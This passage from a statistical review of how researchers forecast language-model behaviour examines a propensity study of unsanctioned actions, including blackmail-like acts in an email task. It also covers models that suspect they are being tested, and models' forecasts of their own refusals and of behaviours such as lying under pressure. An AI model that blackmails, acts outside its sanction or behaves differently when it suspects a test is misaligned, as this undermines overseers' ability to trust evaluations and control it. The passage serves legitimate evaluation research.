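| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 multiplies the rate by about 1.5 only when the rate is low. Two such factors together multiply the odds by 2.25, which would raise a rate from 20% to 36%.

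When the researchers fitted several models or environments together, they gave each model–environment pair its own intercept but used the same factor effects for all pairs. The equation also has no interactions, so a threat has the same estimated effect with and without human review. The researchers tested a few interactions involving whether the action would work, and found none that were significant.

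### Dividing the credit between two kinds of factor

To measure how strategic the behaviour is, the researchers fitted the regression four times for each model: with the strategic factors, with the non-strategic factors, with all twelve, and with intercepts alone. They recorded each fit's log-likelihood, the total log probability it gives to the observed outcomes. If A′, B′ and C′ are the gains of the first three fits over intercepts alone, the strategic share is

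(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′.

Suppose a regression with only intercepts has a log-likelihood of −5,000 on 10,000 trials. Adding only the strategic factors raises it by 100, adding only the non-strategic factors raises it by 80, and adding all twelve raises it by 160. The strategic factors therefore add 100 if they enter the regression first, and 160 − 80 = 80 if they enter after the others. The average is 90, or 56% of the total gain. This average over the orders of entry is called the Shapley value in game theory.

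The share doesn't measure how well the factors predict behaviour. Gains of 10, 8 and 16 would also give 56%. Even the larger gains only improve the average log score from 0.500 to 0.484.

Across 17 models, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained log-likelihood, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. The researchers left out the other six models as inconclusive because each had more than a 5% chance that at least one of the three fits with factors was no better than intercepts alone. The estimated share for these models would mostly have reflected the prior.

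UK AISI acknowledges that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of factors could have produced a different split. The non-strategic factors also have 34 possible values in total, compared with 19 for the strategic factors, which gives them more parameters to fit noise. Järviniemi and colleagues realised late in the project that they should have corrected for this, and they expect a correction would raise the strategic shares slightly.

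The results for single factors are easier to interpret. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Stated goals and goal conflicts raised the rate, as expected, in 92% of the cases with a significant effect. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything had little influence, which is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences. However, the researchers add that they had made this factor harder to notice than the goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs.

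They found no overall trend with capability, except that more capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this difference came from one environment, in which a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of all trials. About three quarters of the trials had a conflict, so its failure rate must have been around 70% in those and near 0% in the rest, and the 53% average describes neither condition.

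A predictor of all-or-nothing behaviour needs features like this, but the meaning of this one is less clear. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the judge still counted that as unsanctioned. When the researchers dropped the four environments with the most debatable labels, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

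### What single trials reward

A log-likelihood is minus the total log score, so a regression scores best when it predicts the correct average rate for each combination of factors. This makes regression a sound way to estimate the factors' effects. But it doesn't show whether the behaviour is all or nothing in a given situation, because the study rarely ran the same situation twice.

The environments with all 12 factors have about 7.4 million possible combinations. Even the most likely combination comes up only about once in 28,000 draws, and no model ran more than 9,066 trials in any of these environments. The data therefore contain close to one response per situation, so log-likelihood can't distinguish between predictors that predict the same average.

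Suppose the regression gives a 20% rate of unsanctioned behaviour for some combination of factors. The AI model may have a 20% chance of misbehaving in every run, or a detail outside the regression, such as the wording of an email, may make it misbehave every time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in ten runs of one exact scenario would be 11% in the first case and 80% in the second.

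### Factors left out of the regression

Such details did vary. Each environment had extra features that the main regression ignored, and the researchers chose each goal at random from a list of eight. Rephrasing a user's request made almost no difference, but some other features, such as whether a security alert was written theatrically, had large effects.

Random assignment keeps omitted features from biasing a comparison, such as threat versus no threat, but these features still shrink the odds ratio. For example, if an omitted feature puts half the scenarios at a 5% rate and half at 80%, a threat that multiplies the odds by 4 in every scenario raises these rates to 17% and 94%. The average rate rises from 42.5% to 55.8%, an odds ratio of only 1.7. That figure is correct for the average over scenarios but would badly understate the threat's effect in any one of them. The shrinkage is greater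 when the scenarios are closer to all-or-nothing.

A regression can allow for omitted features by giving each scenario its own random intercept. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a different behaviour, whether a model gives a valid answer to a forced choice between A and B. Each item's log-odds of a valid answer can deviate from what the included features predict, and the regression estimates the typical size of these deviations. This method requires more than one response per item, which the propensity study mostly lacks.

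Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another extension, in which a model's sensitivity to each factor could differ between environments. They didn't use it because it would have needed many more environments than they could build.

The identity of the target model can be the most important feature. Weidener and colleagues gave their models 15 extra prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, three refused at most 1.3% of the time, and seven refused between 9% and 73% of the time. Yet the refusal rate for each prompt, averaged over the models, ranged only from 49% to 70%. A predictor given the prompt but not the model would almost always forecast a middling rate, which would be far off for most of the models. The propensity study avoids this error by giving each model–environment pair its own intercept.

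### Pairs with no cases

The separate intercepts cause trouble for the 74 of 253 model–environment pairs that had no unsanctioned behaviour in any trial. The log-likelihood of such a pair keeps rising as b falls, so the data place no lower limit on the rate. For example, GPT-5 had no unsanctioned behaviour in 793 trials of an email task, adapted from earlier work, that involved blackmail or similar acts. This suggests only that its rate on that task is below about 0.4%.

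The regression's forecasts of rare behaviour in these pairs would depend largely on the prior. The researchers gave each intercept a normal prior with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. Ignoring the factors, this gives a median estimate of about 0.04% after 793 trials without a case. A standard deviation of 1 would give about 0.3%, or 32 expected cases in 10,000 trials instead of 4.

These pairs also contribute almost nothing to the estimated effects, because intercepts alone fit them nearly perfectly. All 678 of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, summarising security alerts, so any estimate of what drives its behaviour depends on that environment alone. A regression that pools many models applies the factor effects estimated from other pairs to a pair with no cases. It then predicts that a goal conflict multiplies that pair's odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, though nobody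 has seen the model misbehave in that environment, with or without a conflict.

Only three pairs had rates above 95%. The rates form a large group near zero and hardly any second peak, as with harmful requests to small models. But each rate is an average over many combinations of factors, not the rate for one fixed situation.

### Does the study test its predictions?

Järviniemi and colleagues report no test on held-out trials, no calibration check and no posterior predictive check in the paper or its appendices. They aimed to explain behaviour rather than forecast it, but without these checks the study is only weak evidence about how well such a regression would predict behaviour.

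One appendix does measure fit. For a few model–environment pairs, the researchers reran a random subset of the configurations 29 more times each, giving 30 runs per configuration. They used the frequencies in those runs to estimate the best log score that any predictor could reach from the configuration alone. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement over a constant forecast the regression achieved. For example, if a constant forecast scored 0.50 and the best possible score were 0.30, a regression that scored 0.40 would have achieved half of the possible improvement.

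On average, a regression that included the environment-specific features achieved roughly half. The 12-factor version often achieved much less. One estimate was above 100%, which is impossible and shows how imprecise the method was. The researchers attribute another, low figure to a random choice of which transcripts the model had to review, which neither regression included.

This is direct evidence that features missing from the 12-factor regression matter. The score comes from the trials used to fit the regression, so it isn't a held-out test. The paper also doesn't give the counts behind the percentages. Thirty runs of one configuration are enough to see whether a model nearly always or nearly never misbehaves in it, and to score a forecast of the number of runs in which it misbehaves.

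The results are also harder to use as forecasts because Claude Opus 4.5 may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. In one environment, it voiced at least some suspicion that it was in a test in 69% of the transcripts checked. The newest models in the study have also since been replaced.

### Propensities with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do test predictions on new tasks. They start from the observation that more of a tendency isn't always better or worse. An agent that is choosing between investments can fail by being too reckless or too cautious. Their *bilogistic* model therefore gives each task a band, from l to u, in which a model's propensity θ should lie:

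P(success) = A × g(a′(θ − l)) × g(a′(u − θ)).

As before, g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first g term falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second does so when θ is too high. The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a base slope and r is half the width of the band, so narrower bands have sharper edges. The factor A = 1/g(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its edges. If u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve that educational testers use to model ability.

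One question offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1, following a written rubric, set the band for risk aversion at −1 to 3, where negative numbers mean risk-seeking. With a base slope of 1, a model with θ = 1 always picks the $500, one with θ = −1 picks it 54% of the time, and one with θ = −2 picks it 17% of the time. Maximum likelihood estimation from several hundred such questions gave θ = −2.79 for Llama 3.2 without special instructions, which implies a 5% chance of choosing the $500.

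The researchers then told models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels of strength. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured θ was at least 0.9. One of the exceptions was a Nemotron model told to be more or less introverted, where the correlation was 0.12.

For the tests on new tasks, the researchers trained a random forest, a general-purpose machine-learning method, to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. They did not put the measured θ into the bilogistic formula. They compared forecasts from ratings of the abilities a question demands with forecasts that also used ratings of its propensity demands. The results therefore support the ratings but provide little evidence about the formula.

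The first test used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied. Forecasts were scored by AUC, the chance that a success gets a higher forecast than a failure. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70. In the second test, the researchers held out each of six public benchmarks in turn and trained on the other five. Adding propensity ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 (p = 0.38). Propensity ratings seem to help a little on unfamiliar kinds of task, where forecasting is hardest.

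AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. In the running example, the informed predictor has an AUC of 0.95, and a predictor that forecast 0.49 for the low group and 0.51 for the high group would have the same AUC. But its Brier score would be 0.241, worse than the uniform predictor's 0.210. It would also predict 4,960 compliant answers from 1,000 prompts instead of 3,000. A gain in AUC is therefore evidence of better sorting, but it doesn't test whether the average or the distribution is right.

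### Strategic games and an R squared of 0.51

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel forecast choices in game-theory scenarios that involve cooperation, competition and coordination. They collected over 200,000 choices by seven models. The models differed widely, and the same instruction to be "rational" shifted some models' choices in opposite directions, so a forecast that treats all models alike would miss these differences.

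The method uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others. It reached an average R squared of 0.51 on the held-out behaviour, and 0.70 at best. R squared is 1 minus the forecasts' mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so an average of 0.51 means that the forecasts had about half the squared error of always forecasting the mean, which is a useful improvement from so few calibration scenarios.

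How good an R squared of 0.51 is depends on whether the outcomes are single responses or counts. The informed predictor in the running example has an R squared of 0.81 on single responses, the most any predictor could get, because the remaining variation is chance. On counts out of ten, the same forecasts have an R squared of 0.98.

Predictors with the same R squared can also have different predictive distributions, and the differences can be largest when outcomes cluster near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model always cooperates in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The following four predictors all have an R squared of 0.51 on its cooperation rates. The table shows how often each predicts no cooperation in ten decisions, which happens in 50% of scenarios, and its average log score on the ten decisions.

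| Predictor | Expected share with none in ten | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 35% or 65% per decision, always on the correct side | 0.7% | 4.31 |
| Forecasts 14% or 86% per decision, on the correct side 86% of the time | 11% | 4.10 |
| Gives an 86% chance that all ten decisions go one way and 14% that all go the other, with the likelier way correct 86% of the time | 50% | 0.41 |
| Forecasts exactly 0% or 100%, on the correct side 88% of the time | 50% | infinite |

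The predictors in the second and third rows have identical point forecasts, but their log scores differ by a factor of ten because one places the uncertainty in each decision and the other in which kind of scenario it is. The predictor in the first row sorts every scenario correctly but gives little probability to the all-or-nothing outcomes that always occur. The predictor in the last row forecasts all-or-nothing outcomes but sometimes predicts the wrong one with certainty. Someone who saw only 0.51 couldn't tell which of these predictors produced it.

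Accurate forecasts can also have a low R squared. If a target model always complies with 2% of prompts and never with the rest, a predictor that always forecasts refusal is right 98% of the time. Its R squared is still slightly below zero, because the outcomes vary little and a constant forecast of 2% has a smaller squared error.

### The missing comparison for refusal

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken several predictors of refusal rates with similar average errors and compared them by log score on counts, CRPS or a distance between distributions. The argument that distributional fit distinguishes between such predictors for refusal is based on mathematics, simulation and results for other behaviours.

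The closest work on refusal is *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which compares ways to estimate how often the small model Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests that it refused 100 times out of 100. The proposed method blends the model's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities of each next fragment of text, with those of a less safety-trained variant. It measures compliance at blends where compliance is common, then extends the trend back to the original model. This needed about a thirtieth as many responses as plain sampling. The comparison covers how many responses it takes to estimate a rate, not the distribution of outcomes at a given average error.

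Researchers in other fields do make the full comparison. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) evaluates product demand forecasts by CRPS and the probability integral transform, alongside mean absolute error and root mean squared error. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adds a penalty during training to stop a model from predicting the average for every case when the outcomes have two peaks. The penalty is based on the distance between the predicted and observed distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance.

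Jiang and colleagues already have a suitable pair of predictors, although for correct answers to maths questions. Their beta-binomial model becomes a binomial with the same mean for each question when its spread shrinks to zero. The two versions make identical point forecasts, so any difference between their scores on the counts must come from the spread. A refusal study could fit both versions to one set of prompts and score them on ten or more responses to each prompt in a second set.

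## Self-forecasts: can a model predict its own refusals

A target model can also predict its own behaviour. Asking a model whether it would refuse a request takes much less work than sampling its responses or running a factorial experiment. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B predict their own refusals.

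The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and hate speech. The requests ranged from safe educational questions (level 1) to clearly harmful requests (level 5). Each had two paraphrases, which made 900 wordings per model, plus some extra ones for Llama. For each wording, the model forecast whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then answered the same wording in a new conversation, with no record of the forecast. An automated classifier labelled the answer as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted the first two as refusals.

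### Sensitivity and bias

A predictor can be wrong because it can't tell refusals from compliances, or because it forecasts one of them too readily. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, say the theory applies to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

The theory assumes each case gives the predictor some amount of evidence for a refusal. The evidence follows one bell curve for cases that end in refusal and another, equally wide but centred lower, for cases that end in compliance. The predictor forecasts a refusal whenever the evidence is above a threshold. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Bias* (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means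 the predictor forecasts refusal too readily.

Both measures come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast as refusals, and the false alarm rate F is the share of compliant answers that it forecast as refusals. If z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For example, a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises the rates to 93% and 31%, which leaves d′ at 2 and changes c to −0.5.

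| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 |

Sonnet 4 and Llama have similar sensitivity, but Llama's accuracy is 13 points lower and its calibration error is more than four times as large. A bias towards forecasting refusal can explain both differences. Rates calculated from d′ and c indicate that both models forecast nearly all of their refusals, but Sonnet 4 also forecast refusal for 9% of the requests it went on to answer, and Llama for 22%. With the same d′ and no bias (c = 0), Llama would have been right 95% of the time.

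However, Llama's published figures are inconsistent. Its d′, c and accuracy imply that it refused about 8% of the time, but the accuracies Gondil reports separately for requests that Llama always, sometimes or never refused imply about 40%. If the second set is right, Llama's d′ is only about 2.3 to 2.7, close to GPT-5.2's. The comparison with Sonnet 4 therefore illustrates well how bias lowers accuracy, but it is weak evidence that Llama and Sonnet 4 are equally sensitive.

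### What a constant forecast would score

The figures for the other three models are consistent, so they show how often each model refused and how well a predictor that always forecasts compliance would do. The last column gives the share of that predictor's errors that the self-forecasts avoided.

| Model | Refusal rate | Always forecasting compliance | Self-forecast | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
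| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 74% | 93.0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 75% | 95.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 60% | 88.9% | 72% |

GPT-5.2's self-forecasts were clearly less accurate than Sonnet 4's, but they avoided almost the same share of errors. GPT-5.2's refusals were harder to guess because they were closer to half of all responses. Llama's result depends on which reported refusal rate is right. Its self-forecasts were 80.0% accurate. Always forecasting compliance would be 92% accurate if Llama refused 8% of the time, but only about 60% accurate if it refused 40% of the time.

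The harm levels provide a tougher comparison. Sonnet 4 refused 0.3% of level 3 requests and 57% of level 4 requests, and its totals are consistent with it refusing everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2. If so, a rule that predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance at levels 1 to 3 would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4's own forecasts. The rule has an advantage because the person who built the test set the levels.

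Sonnet 4 and the rule still make different mistakes. At level 4, Sonnet 4 made about 31 errors in 150 forecasts, where the rule would make about 64, so its forecasts carried some information about which of these requests it would refuse. At level 3, Sonnet 4 made about 27 errors in 300, where the rule would make one. Anyone who can see that a request is harmless or clearly harmful can forecast most of the easy cases, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

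### Errors at full confidence

Dividing the confidence rating by five converts a yes-or-no forecast into a probability, with a 5 meaning certainty. This reproduces all four calibration errors to within 0.003 if every forecast not rated 5 was rated 4. But one wrong forecast rated 5 then makes a model's average log score infinite, and all four models made such errors. The last column below instead treats a 5 as 99% and gives the log score on forecasts rated 5.

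| Model | Forecasts at full confidence | Accuracy on them | Share of all errors | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 34% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% | 1.10 |

A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.61, and a correct one has a log loss of 0.01. Llama's average log loss of 1.10 is worse than the 0.69 it would get by forecasting a 50% chance of refusal for every request. Its less confident forecasts were right about 94% of the time, which is more often than its more confident ones.

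Gondil suggests using confidence to decide which requests need human review. This would work fairly well for Sonnet 4.5, where reviewing the 15% of forecasts below full confidence would catch about two thirds of the errors. For GPT-5.2 it would catch only a fifth.

### Requests with mixed outcomes

Accuracy was much lower on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Gondil groups requests by refusal rate, and with three responses per request the groups correspond to zero, one, two or three refusals. (Llama's extra wordings make its column less exact.)

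| Refusals in three responses | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| One | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Two | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Three | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.2 had 75 mixed requests, which made up a quarter of its test but about three quarters of its errors. Each Claude model had between 32 and 38, and Llama had 18.

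Part of this fall in accuracy is unavoidable. If a model makes the same forecast for all three wordings of a mixed request, it can't be right more than two times in three. GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time on these requests, no better than if it had always forecast the more common outcome for each request. Both Claude models did better than that, so their forecasts must have reflected some of the effect of wording. Chance also lowers accuracy. A request with a 10% refusal rate counts as mixed if it happens to produce a refusal, and even a predictor that knew the true rate would probably get that response wrong.

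Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on the requests it never refused to 0.51 on those it refused a third of the time. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first group contains no refusals and so has no hit rate. To avoid infinite values of z, Gondil adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, which here gives a hit rate of 0.5/1, or 50%. Since z(0.5) is zero, d′ then depends only on the false alarm rate, and GPT-5.2's rate of 3.6% in this group gives about 1.8. Accuracy did fall, but the reported 40% to 75% drop in sensitivity is not a reliable measure of that fall.

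### The gap between 40% and 60%

Gondil found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But a request with three responses can only have a measured rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it cannot fall in that range, whatever its true rate is. The one exception is a question about explosives that Sonnet 4.5 got right half the time, which requires an even number of responses. The study's total is 16 responses short of the sum for the four models, so a few requests may have had only two.

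The counts of mixed requests are more informative. A request with a true refusal rate of 50% produces a mixed result three quarters of the time, so GPT-5.2's 75 mixed requests could come from 100 requests that it refuses half the time. A beta-binomial model matched to GPT-5.2's overall refusal rate and number of mixed requests gives a less extreme estimate, with about 23 of the 300 requests having true refusal rates between 40% and 60%. The same calculation gives about 10 for Sonnet 4.

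The counts do support the weaker claim that refusal rates cluster towards 0% and 100%. If GPT-5.2 had refused every request 40% of the time, about 84 requests would have had three matching outcomes, but 225 did. For Sonnet 4, a uniform rate would have given about 127, but there were over 260. The data can't show how close the rates are to those extremes, or how many lie in the middle.

Each wording also got only one response, so a refusal rate of 1/3 could come from a model that always refuses one wording and always answers the other two.

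### When partial refusals count as compliance

The results also depend heavily on how partial refusals are counted. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.7%. This put Llama ahead of GPT-5.2, and it must also have passed Sonnet 4, since both Claude models lost at least 15 points.

GPT-5.2's fall means that at least 289 of its roughly 360 refusals were partial, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another. Under the strict definition, it refused at most 8% of the time, so always forecasting compliance would be right at least 92% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.2's own forecasts were. But the forecasting question was only "Will you refuse to answer this request?", which left no clear way to predict a partial answer, and some of GPT-5.2's errors may reflect a different definition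 of refusal.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model could forecast its refusals well using only general information about how AI assistants usually behave. *Looking Inward* proposes testing for information specific to the model by checking whether it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Gondil's study does not make this comparison.

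In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a similar comparison across nine tests of other behaviours, including giving in to pushback, breaking company policies and lying under pressure. They asked models how often they would show each behaviour under various conditions, then correlated the forecasts with the measured rates. When models saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28. Predicting each model's behaviour from the average of the other models' self-forecasts gave 0.35, and predicting it from the average of their measured behaviour gave 0.53.

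Asking about the model itself clearly lowered forecasts of harmful behaviour, by 0.09 when models saw the questions and by 0.15 when they saw only a description. Someone who needs a forecast may therefore do better to ask about AI agents in general.

This may not hold for refusal, where models differ more. Weidener and colleagues found that refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models, so a single forecast for all models would be badly wrong for many of them. Blandfort and Pawar also left out cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied, which would exclude many all-or-nothing refusals.

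Evidence on self-knowledge more broadly is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models didn't need access to their internal states to perform as they did.

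In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) include questions about whether a change to a prompt would make a model refuse. They subtract the score of the best constant forecast from the model's own. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, beat the constant forecast by only 0.147 on average. The maximum gain is well below 1, however, because a constant forecast that scores 0.95 leaves room for a gain of only 0.05. Training improved the scores, but a model trained to predict its own behaviour didn't consistently predict it better than another model did.

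Rare changes are also hard to learn from. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a model trained to explain which role-play instructions would change its refusals. The instructions so rarely changed whether the model refused that the training data contained almost no examples, and the model never learned to predict a change. This failure would barely lower an accuracy score. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related weakness in a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Asking it to write questions that it would refuse produced far fewer usable ones than generating questions from examples and testing them.

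More direct instructions can change how often a model refuses, so a self-forecast would have to take them into account. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied signal detection theory to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. Across 13 models, system prompts had a much larger effect on bias than on sensitivity. The average bias c, which is higher when a model is more likely to answer, was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it moved in the same direction in every model. There is less evidence for the three frontier models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests. A self-forecast made under one system prompt could easily be too high or too low under another.

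Even if a model accurately forecasts its refusal rate, the forecast doesn't show whether it expects a mix of refusals and compliances or the same response every time. Gondil asked for a yes or no with a confidence rating, and the studies by Blandfort and Pawar and by Zeng and colleagues asked for single rates or choices. Asking for the probability of each possible number of refusals in ten responses would distinguish these cases, and a log score on the actual counts could then test the forecast.
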